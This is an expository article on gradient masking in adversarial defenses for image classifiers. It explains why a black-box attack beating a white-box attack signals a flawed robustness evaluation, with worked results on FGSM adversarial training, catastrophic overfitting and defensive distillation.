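# When black-box attacks beat white-box attacks: a test for gradient masking in adversarial defenses

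## Why a black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known one, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses as its illustration, the attacker takes a photograph of a panda and adds a faint pattern calculated from the model. The model then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

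Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial attacks, usually with a figure for how well the defended model holds up, and many of those figures have been wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defenses are soon shown to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. One common cause is gradient masking, where the defense spoils the information that standard attacks use but leaves the model's errors in place. A fairly easy way to detect it is to attack the model again without using that information. If the second attack does better, the first one missed some of the model's errors.

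### Budget, robust accuracy and the standard attacks

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the picture with a different one, so evaluators limit the change. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and the size of a change is measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks several defenses for small color photographs at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

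Write f(x) for the label that the model assigns to input x, and y for the correct label. The true robust accuracy of the model is the share of inputs that no allowed change can spoil:

$$R^* = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

An evaluator cannot try every x′ for a real image. Carlini and colleagues point out that worst-case robustness is often computable in principle but usually intractable in practice. The evaluator therefore runs some attack *a* and reports R(a), the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. R(a) is an upper bound on R*, because an input that survives *a* may still fail under a better attack.

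The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let J(x, y) be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The gradient of J with respect to x lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

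That takes a single gradient computation, and it works to the extent that the slope at the starting point holds good all the way out to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on this much less. It takes many steps of a smaller size α, computes a fresh gradient at each one, and pulls the result back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

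Here Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the allowed distance of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Athalye and colleagues run between 100 and 10,000 iterations of gradient descent, depending on how many the attack needs to converge. FGSM and PGD are both white-box attacks when they use the gradients of the defended model, including any preprocessing the defense adds.

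A transfer attack does not use the defended model's gradients. The attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the defended model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that attackers can train the surrogate themselves. They sent synthetic inputs to a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service, and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute. The reason this works is less settled, but their explanation is that models trained on the same task have correlated gradients. They compared the gradient signs of a digit classifier with those of its substitutes, and a chi-square test for independence gave scores above 61,000 for every substitute, compared with 596 for a pair of random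 sign matrices.

A query attack feeds altered inputs directly to the defended model, without a surrogate, and uses the outputs to guide its search. Score-based versions can estimate a gradient from the class probabilities. For example, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all pixels at once in random directions and compares the outputs. Decision-based versions have less information because they use only the predicted label.

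### The inclusion argument

Let B be the set of all attacks open to someone without the model's weights, and W the set of all attacks open to someone who has them. Every attack in B is also in W. The holder of the weights can train a surrogate as well as anyone, and can answer any query by running the model at home, so a transfer attack or a query attack is simply a white-box attacker's option to leave the weights alone. Since a stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy,

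$$B \subseteq W \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_{a \in W} R(a) \;\le\; \min_{b \in B} R(b)$$

The best attack with the weights is at least as strong as the best attack without them. Now suppose that an evaluator runs a particular gradient attack *w* and a particular black-box attack *b*, with the same budget and the same goal, and *b* wins. Then

$$\min_{a \in W} R(a) \;\le\; R(b) \;<\; R(w)$$

and *w* falls short of the best available white-box attack by at least R(w) − R(b).

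"White-box" has two meanings in this argument. It can mean any attack available to someone who has the model's weights, which includes every black-box attack. It can also mean the one gradient attack that the evaluator ran, which need not beat a given black-box attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) moves from the first meaning to the second when it argues that black-box attacks are a subset of white-box attacks and concludes that both FGSM and PGD should outperform SPSA on any network without masked gradients. That is a fair expectation for PGD but not for FGSM, which takes only one step. A search that takes many steps can beat FGSM on a model whose loss is curved, even if its gradients are not masked.

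If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the robust accuracy measured with the white-box attack is too high. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. PGD succeeds on 400 of them, and the defense's inventors report 60% robust accuracy. A transfer attack at the same budget succeeds on 550, so the true figure is at most 45%. If 50 of the images on which PGD succeeded survived the transfer attack, the two attacks together succeed on 600 images and the bound drops to 40%. These bounds hold regardless of how the defense works or why PGD did badly, because the successful perturbations exist and anyone can check them by feeding them to the model.

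Blaming the defense for a black-box win requires further evidence. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), which runs this check on its own method, takes a black-box win as a sign that the white-box attack is weak and that the defense is obfuscating gradients. The inclusion argument establishes the first claim, but obfuscation is only one possible cause of the weakness. PGD may have run for too few steps or with a poor step size, or the code may contain a bug. Athalye and colleagues describe the link in the other direction, saying that black-box attacks *often* do better when a defense obfuscates its gradients. Before taking a black-box win as proof of masking, an evaluator has to rule out a badly run attack.

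A defense that shows a reversal can still be useful. In the example above, 45% may still be far better than the same model would score without the defense. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under white-box attack combined with fair accuracy under black-box attack as a mixture of obfuscated gradients and real improvement, and it calls telling the two apart "nontrivial".

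### How a gradient misses a nearby error

An attack with full access to a model can miss a mistake well inside its perturbation budget, because a gradient describes only the area right around a point.

The clearest case is a thought experiment from OpenAI. Most image classifiers can output either probabilities or just the name of the most likely class. If a model switches from probabilities to class names, a tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before the switch. An attacker can train their own smooth model, build adversarial examples on it, and try them on the model that outputs only class names, where they very often work.

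Masking can also leave a gradient that points the wrong way. In a simple example, an input has a single pixel, which the attacker may change by at most 1 in either direction, and the model has two classes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so the model is right when the loss is below about 0.69. The values below are invented, except that the surrogate's follow an ordinary logistic curve.

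| Change to the pixel | Loss, defended model with flat curve | Loss, defended model with misleading curve | Loss, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0 (original input) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| +0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.95 |

Both defended models are wrong at +1. On the flat curve, the gradient at the original input is zero, so a gradient attack stays where it started. On the misleading curve, the loss rises slightly to the left, so FGSM jumps to −1, where the model is still right. PGD does a little better, but it gets stuck on the small bump at −0.2 with a loss of 0.3, well short of an error. The surrogate's loss rises steadily to the right, so FGSM on the surrogate goes to +1, and the same perturbation fools both defended models.

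Starting PGD from a random point would sometimes work here, since a start far enough to the right lands on the slope that leads to the error. On a real model, how much this helps depends on how far the bad region extends. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which drew the flat version of this picture, predicts that the effect will be worse in more than one dimension, and an image has thousands of dimensions.

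A surrogate helps only if its loss rises toward an error that the defended model shares. In the picture, the attack would have found no error if the surrogate's loss had risen to the left instead.

Real loss surfaces have these shapes. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, plotted the loss of an FGSM-trained digit classifier around one input. The loss barely changed along the model's own gradient sign across most of the budget, while the gradient sign of a different model led to an error. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted a slice of the loss of a more recent defense, with one axis pointing at a known adversarial example. The surface was extremely spiky, full of local dips that trap a gradient search. The same paper defines a defense as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully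 line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This definition covers the flat, misleading and spiky cases.

### Where the test comes from

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking in the same work in which they attacked MetaMind. They reasoned that even if a defender doesn't publish the directions in which a model is sensitive, an attacker can discover them by other means, and the same attack can then succeed. They used transfer from a substitute model, which at least some of the time got past each of the two most successful defenses of the day, FGSM-based adversarial training and defensive distillation (training a model on the softened probabilities of an earlier one). *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) presents the inclusion argument as common sense: an attacker who knows that a defense hides the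 gradient can just switch to a transfer attack.

Tramèr and colleagues focused on this reversal. They found that FGSM-trained models resisted perturbations computed on themselves much better than perturbations computed by the same method on other models. They called this "paradoxical" because the white-box attacker is the stronger one, and they urged researchers to always test new defenses on transferred examples too. The paradox disappears once we recognize that a white-box attacker could do more than run FGSM.

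In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. From this work they drew up a list of five warning signs, one of which is that black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. The other four are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget succeed less than 100% of the time, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

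*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) splits the black-box item into separate entries for white-box against black-box attacks, gradient-based against gradient-free attacks, and white-box attacks against transfer from a similar substitute. This division is useful because query attacks and transfer attacks can fail for different reasons. Athalye and colleagues warned that the five behaviors in their own list may not perfectly characterize every case of masking.

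## FGSM-trained models: the order reversed on MNIST and ImageNet

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model as it learns and trains it to label the altered images correctly. The attack has to run again on every batch because perturbations computed on an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. An attack with N gradient steps makes training about N times slower (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*). FGSM needs only one step, which made it attractive for large models, but training with it also produced the reversals that Tramèr and colleagues called paradoxical.

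### Two ways to lower the training loss

Let θ stand for the model's weights and J_θ for its loss. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x', y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer uses the output of an attack in its place. With FGSM, the problem becomes

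$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J_\theta(x^{adv}, y)\big]$$

The weights now affect the training loss in two ways. They determine the loss on the perturbed image, and they also determine the gradient that FGSM follows to perturb it. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model classify strong perturbations correctly, or by distorting the gradient until FGSM yields only weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can reach a global minimum either way. At the robust minimum, no allowed perturbation does much damage, so FGSM fails because there is nothing to find:

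$$J_\theta(x^{adv}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x', y) \;\approx\; 0$$

At the other minimum, which they call degenerate, damaging perturbations exist and FGSM lands far from them:

$$J_\theta(x^{adv}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x', y)$$

The training loss includes only the left-hand side, so it can be equally low in both cases. The misleading curve in the one-pixel example above has the degenerate shape. A developer who trained on that input with FGSM would see a low loss and no sign of the error.

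A transfer attack can expose the degenerate minimum because the surrogate's gradient does not depend on θ.

### The reversal on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digit images. After each ordinary training batch, they computed FGSM examples on the current model and trained on those too. They then ran FGSM on the finished model, and separately on a surrogate trained on that model's answers to queries. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that succeeded.

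| Training ε | Attack ε | FGSM on the defended model | FGSM transferred from the surrogate | FGSM on the surrogate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% | 99.48% |

The model trained at 0.15 shows a clear reversal. An evaluator who ran only direct FGSM at 0.3 would report a robust accuracy of about 90%, but the transferred examples prove that it is at most about 61%. At an attack budget of 0.4, they lower the bound from about 57% to 29%.

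When the model is trained at 0.3, the transfer attack beats direct FGSM by only 0.4 percentage points at an attack budget of 0.3, a gap too small to interpret without a significance check. At a budget of 0.4, the normal order returns, and direct FGSM succeeds almost three times as often as transfer. The same training method can thus produce a reversal at one setting and not at another, so an evaluator has to test the particular model rather than pass or fail adversarial training as a whole.

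Papernot and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the training perturbations. In their view, training on small perturbations smooths the model only close to the training images, which masks the gradient there, while training on larger ones stops the black-box attack. The table is too small to establish this, because the training budget and the amount by which the attack exceeds it vary together. Both attacks on the model trained at 0.15 use at least twice its training budget, while the attacks on the other model exceed its budget by at most a third.

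Later results also count against the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues trained five MNIST models with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and attacked them at the same budget, and black-box attacks beat white-box attacks on four of the five. One convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM examples made on itself and 29.3% of those made on an undefended model with a different architecture. For another, the rates were 2.2% and 10.7%. A training budget of 0.3 therefore doesn't prevent masking. The weak transfer that Papernot and colleagues saw at that budget may be due as much to their surrogate as to the defended model.

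The one exception among the five used input dropout, which blanks out random parts of each image during training. It misclassified 11.6% of its own FGSM examples and at most 8.9% of the transferred ones. When Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture without the dropout layer, the reversal appeared, and the model misclassified 4.3% of its own examples and 17.9% of the transferred ones. They believe the random blanking makes the perturbations seen in training more varied. Adding input dropout to the other architectures helped only marginally.

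### The ImageNet model that looked robust

Results on MNIST, an easy task, often don't carry over to harder ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs. They made half of the 32 images in each training batch adversarial and drew the perturbation size for each at random, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because a model trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size.

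They did not use plain FGSM for the final model. When they trained and tested with it, the model did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, with 87.0% accuracy at a budget of 16 compared with 76.6% on the originals. An attack that makes the model more accurate is clearly not doing its job. They called the effect label leaking: FGSM uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change, and the model can learn to read the label off the change. So they switched to a one-step attack that never uses the correct label. It takes the class that the model considers least likely, y_LL, and moves the image toward it:

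$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The adversarially trained model reached 73.9% accuracy on these examples at a budget of 16, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was only 1.5% against a version of the same attack that took many small steps.

Kurakin and colleagues reported that failure, but they thought it mattered less when the attacker lacked the model's weights. In tests between undefended models, one-step FGSM examples that fooled their source model also fooled another model 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 9% to 15% for the iterative attack toward the least likely class. Their trained model had learned to resist one-step attacks, and the iterative attacks that broke it rarely transferred. They concluded that the poor transfer of iterative attacks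 "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

This argument has a gap because they had measured the model's resistance to one-step attacks with perturbations computed on the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained Inception v3 with perturbations computed on other models. They trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way and added three undefended networks. They then generated one-step least-likely-class examples on each of the five networks and tested them on all five. The perturbation budget was 16/256, and the table gives the share of 10,000 test inputs that each model misclassified.

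| Model under attack | Examples made on the model itself | Examples made on the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | 60.2% | 30.9% to 39.2% |
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 35.1% to 43.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 30.8% to 38.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 25.7% to 31.0% |

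On both adversarially trained models, attacks from all four outside sources beat the white-box attack. A coding error in the white-box attack is an unlikely explanation, because the same attack easily beats the outside sources on all three undefended models, which include ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures.

The reversal looks even larger when we subtract the errors the models make without any attack. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean test images, so the white-box attack adds only about 5 percentage points of error, while the best transferred examples add about 14. Inception ResNet v2 misclassifies 19.8% of clean images, and the two attacks add about 2 and 11 points respectively.

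Adversarial training still made the model somewhat harder to fool, but much less so than one would infer from the white-box figure. Tramèr and colleagues later ran 20 transfer attacks from three other networks, and the most effective caused 40.8% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 51.2% on the undefended one.

The many-step attack was stronger evidence against white-box robustness than the transfer results. It had already cut accuracy to 1.5%, while the best transferred one-step examples left it at about 64%. But the transfer results refuted the inference about black-box attackers, and they strongly suggested that the one-step attack was failing because of the model's gradient.

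### Checking the gradient directly

Tramèr and colleagues followed up that hint by measuring how well the one-step attack raised the loss. They divided the loss it reached by the loss an iterative attack reached on the same images. The iterative attack's loss stands in for the true maximum, which is unknown, so the true ratio can only be lower. Over 1,000 test images, the ratio was 19% for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training. On some of the MNIST models, it fell to 0%.

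They also compared the directions of the one-step and many-step perturbations. If the loss were linear, both attacks would push the image in the same direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

Vanishing gradients do not explain these numbers, because the average gradient length rose from 0.10 on the ordinary model to 0.17 on the adversarially trained one. It therefore resembles the misleading curve in the one-pixel example more than the flat one, and an evaluator who checked only for tiny gradients would have passed the model.

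Adversarial training made the attack itself produce weaker perturbations, as expected at a degenerate minimum. The undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those made on its adversarially trained counterpart. For examples made on the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 36.6% and 30.9%. If the model had only learned to recognize one-step perturbations, as in label leaking, the perturbations should have remained as effective against other networks.

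### One random step before the gradient

If the misleading part of the loss surface lies close to the original image, an attacker can step away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, then spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary gradient step from the new position:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{adv} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y_{LL})\big)$$

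Here 𝒩(0, I) is random noise drawn independently for each pixel. The attack computes a single gradient and stays within the same total budget. With α = ε/2, half of that budget goes to a random step that doesn't depend on the model, so one might expect a weaker attack.

Adding the random step raised error from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and from 21.4% to 37.5% on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Error on the undefended networks rose by only about 6 to 10 percentage points. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the attack with the random step also beat one that took two gradient steps and no random step, which reached 58.3%. Two gradient steps did better on every other network in the comparison. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction.

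The random step also removed the reversal on ImageNet. The white-box version now beat its own transferred versions on all five networks, and its 64.8% was far above the best plain transfer's 36.3%. Under the inclusion argument, a reversal should end this way. But a single random step isn't always enough. On the MNIST network that had gone from 3.7% to 29.3% under transfer, the random-step attack reached only 17.1%, so transfer still gave the tighter bound.

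Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy, in which some of the training perturbations come from other, fixed networks. Those perturbations don't depend on the weights being trained, so distorting the model's gradient doesn't weaken them. In an Inception v3 trained this way with three outside networks, the loss ratio recovered from 7% to 18%, and the one-step white-box attack was again stronger than transfer attacks, causing 43.3% error compared with at most 33.4%. Yet the model was about as vulnerable to iterative and random-step white-box attacks as before, so repairing the gradient near the image had not made it robust. Transfer attacks also improved, and a 2020 update to the paper reports that a newer one cut the accuracy of the paper's most robust ImageNet model to 22%.

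### Catastrophic overfitting

These results gave FGSM training a bad reputation, and adding the random step to training did not fix the method at first. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST model on their random-step attack. The model correctly classified more than 90% of the examples from that attack but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong and colleagues then made FGSM training work by letting the random start fall anywhere within the budget and tuning the size of the gradient step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with a budget of 8/255, their best FGSM-trained model kept 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. A model trained with 7-step PGD under the same accelerated schedule kept 50.69%, but took more than five times as long to train. On small MNIST networks, they computed the exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, which was 96.8% after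 FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. FGSM training can therefore reach the robust minimum, at least on an easy task with a small budget.

Small changes to the recipe made it fail. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the random start and also with a gradient step of 16/255, although accuracy on clean images stayed above 85% in both cases. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero in the middle of training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack, and finds that accuracy under FGSM rises on test images as well, so the model has not simply memorized its training images.

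*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Until about the 23rd pass through the training data, FGSM was nearly as good an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have thought the defense had become twice as good.

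This is the degenerate minimum again, now with a record of the moment at which a model falls into it. To see what happens to the gradient, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well it agrees with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x + \eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Alignment is 1 if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region, in which case FGSM finds the best possible perturbation. It is near 0 if the gradients are almost perpendicular, in which case one step from the original image gives the attacker little information. Alignment dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

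The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD training to use only full-budget changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety of that kind does not seem to matter. They argue that the random start makes the perturbations shorter on average, and that the gradient is more reliable over a shorter distance. When they dropped the randomness and cut the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, the model reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step, all with early stopping. This is good evidence for their explanation, which also fits their finding that the random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. It raised the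 largest workable training budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards aligned gradients.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle in the field. Researchers have not agreed on what the model learns when it collapses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which the model has learned to respond to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking ten years earlier. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed model has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

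According to *SORA* (2026), the standard sign of the collapse is that robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. Developers can watch for this during training. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped when it dropped, which gave them a model with 38.86% robust accuracy from a run that would otherwise have ended at zero. The method in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checks a random validation batch after every 20 training batches and switches to PGD training when it detects overfitting.

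These checks compare two white-box attacks, so they don't need a surrogate. A multi-step attack that does worse than a single-step one is another warning sign that Athalye and colleagues listed. The comparison works here because a collapsed model's gradients mislead FGSM but not PGD, so it would miss a defense whose gradients mislead both.

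## Defensively distilled models: vanished gradients exposed by transfer

When the gradient is zero, neither FGSM nor PGD can take a step from its starting point, so comparing them reveals nothing. Defensive distillation produces models with such gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on digit images from about 95% to under 0.5%. Four of the five also worked on the black-box attack that first got around it.

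### Training at one temperature, testing at another

The last layer of a classifier turns a score for each class, the logit, into a probability. The usual formula for this is the softmax. Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature, which divides every logit. If z_i(x) is the logit of class i, its probability is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defense has four steps:

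1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label might give an image a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, so the second network learns that the two digits look alike. The inventors expected this to prevent overconfident predictions and make the model smoother. They also reasoned that attacks exploit large gradients, so a defense should make them small. Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which the inventors gave as the reason the attack failed.

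Some of the analysis in the original defensive distillation paper should have raised doubts about the defense. The paper showed that perfect training would make the second network's outputs identical to the teacher's, so any benefit from the soft labels has to come from imperfect training. It also rejected another defense because limiting a model's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains it only very near the training examples. The same objection applies to any defense that works by shrinking gradients.

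The fourth step doesn't change any predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest whether or not all the logits are divided by 100. The second network therefore makes the same mistakes at T = 1 as at T = 100. The switch can only make adversarial examples harder to find, not remove them, much as in OpenAI's thought experiment about a model that outputs class names instead of probabilities.

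### How the gradient rounds to zero

During training, the softmax receives the logits divided by T. To reach the same confidence as an ordinary network, the distilled network must make its logits about T times larger. The logits are no longer divided by T at test time, but they remain large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) on MNIST models was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

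With two classes, the effect on an attack is easy to calculate. Let d be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}\,\nabla_x d$$

If an ordinary network's logits are 10 apart, the fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. FGSM still works, because multiplying a gradient by a small positive number doesn't change any signs. In a network distilled at T = 100, the gap is about 1,000 and the fraction is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of d is about 100 times larger than before, but multiplying it by zero still gives zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and so does PGD if it starts there.

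The failure thus comes from rounding. With exact arithmetic, even a gradient 10³⁰ times smaller would give FGSM the same directions in this two-class example. The argument also applies without soft labels, so a network trained at T = 100 on ordinary labels and tested at T = 1 should saturate in much the same way.

Later experiments also found zero gradients. In *TEAM* (2020), every component of the gradient was zero at T = 100, which stopped both FGSM and DeepFool, an iterative attack. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested models distilled at T = 50 on three datasets. On two of them, FGSM usually returned the image unchanged, and its output failed to fool any model, including undefended ones. Evaluators can easily check for this problem by also testing the attack's output on an undefended model. If the output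 fools neither model, the attack may not be perturbing the images.

Average gradient length is a poor check for vanished gradients in distilled models. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the distilled model's gradient vanished for most images but was so large for some others that the model had the highest average of any they compared. Counting the images with a zero gradient is a better check.

### Transfer from an undistilled surrogate

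Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST models at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each with FGSM at a range of budgets. They computed the perturbations once on the distilled model and once on an undistilled surrogate trained on the distilled model's outputs for their queries. The direct attack failed, but the attack transferred from the surrogate succeeded at every temperature.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, ran direct FGSM attacks at ε = 0.3 on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The attacks succeeded 88.03% of the time on an undistilled network but less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100. They concluded that the defense works against FGSM as well as against the attack its inventors first tested it on. The transfer experiment shows that this conclusion went too far, because the success rates measured how well FGSM could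 compute a perturbation on the distilled model and gave little evidence of how the model would respond to one.

The surrogate learned only from predicted labels, which do not depend on the temperature, so it could copy the distilled model's decision boundaries without inheriting the enormous logits. Papernot and colleagues gave a slightly different explanation, which they also applied to FGSM training on small perturbations. They argued that the defense smooths the model close to the training points, while the undistilled surrogate keeps its useful gradients. Both accounts predict the reversal, but they differ on whether distillation makes the model smoother. Direct attacks that avoid the saturated softmax can help settle this question.

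### Direct attacks that avoid the saturation

The original evaluation used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack that uses gradients to pick a few pixels and then changes them drastically. Carlini and Wagner first broke the defense by repairing this attack, dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They also simplified the rule for picking pixels and changed one pixel at a time rather than two. At T = 100, the repaired attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helps.

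One version of JSMA uses the logits directly, so its gradients never vanish, but it also failed on distilled models. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, but the attack may reject a useful pixel because of it. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes about T times larger. A white-box attack can therefore fail on a distilled model even when its gradients are not zero, and checking for zero gradients would not reveal the problem.

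Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built new attacks, including one that minimizes the ℓ2 size of the perturbation together with a loss computed on the logits. For a target class t, the loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the gap between the largest non-target logit and the target class's logit. It is computed without the softmax, so softmax saturation does not affect it. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target logit must exceed all others, and it can be zero for direct attacks.

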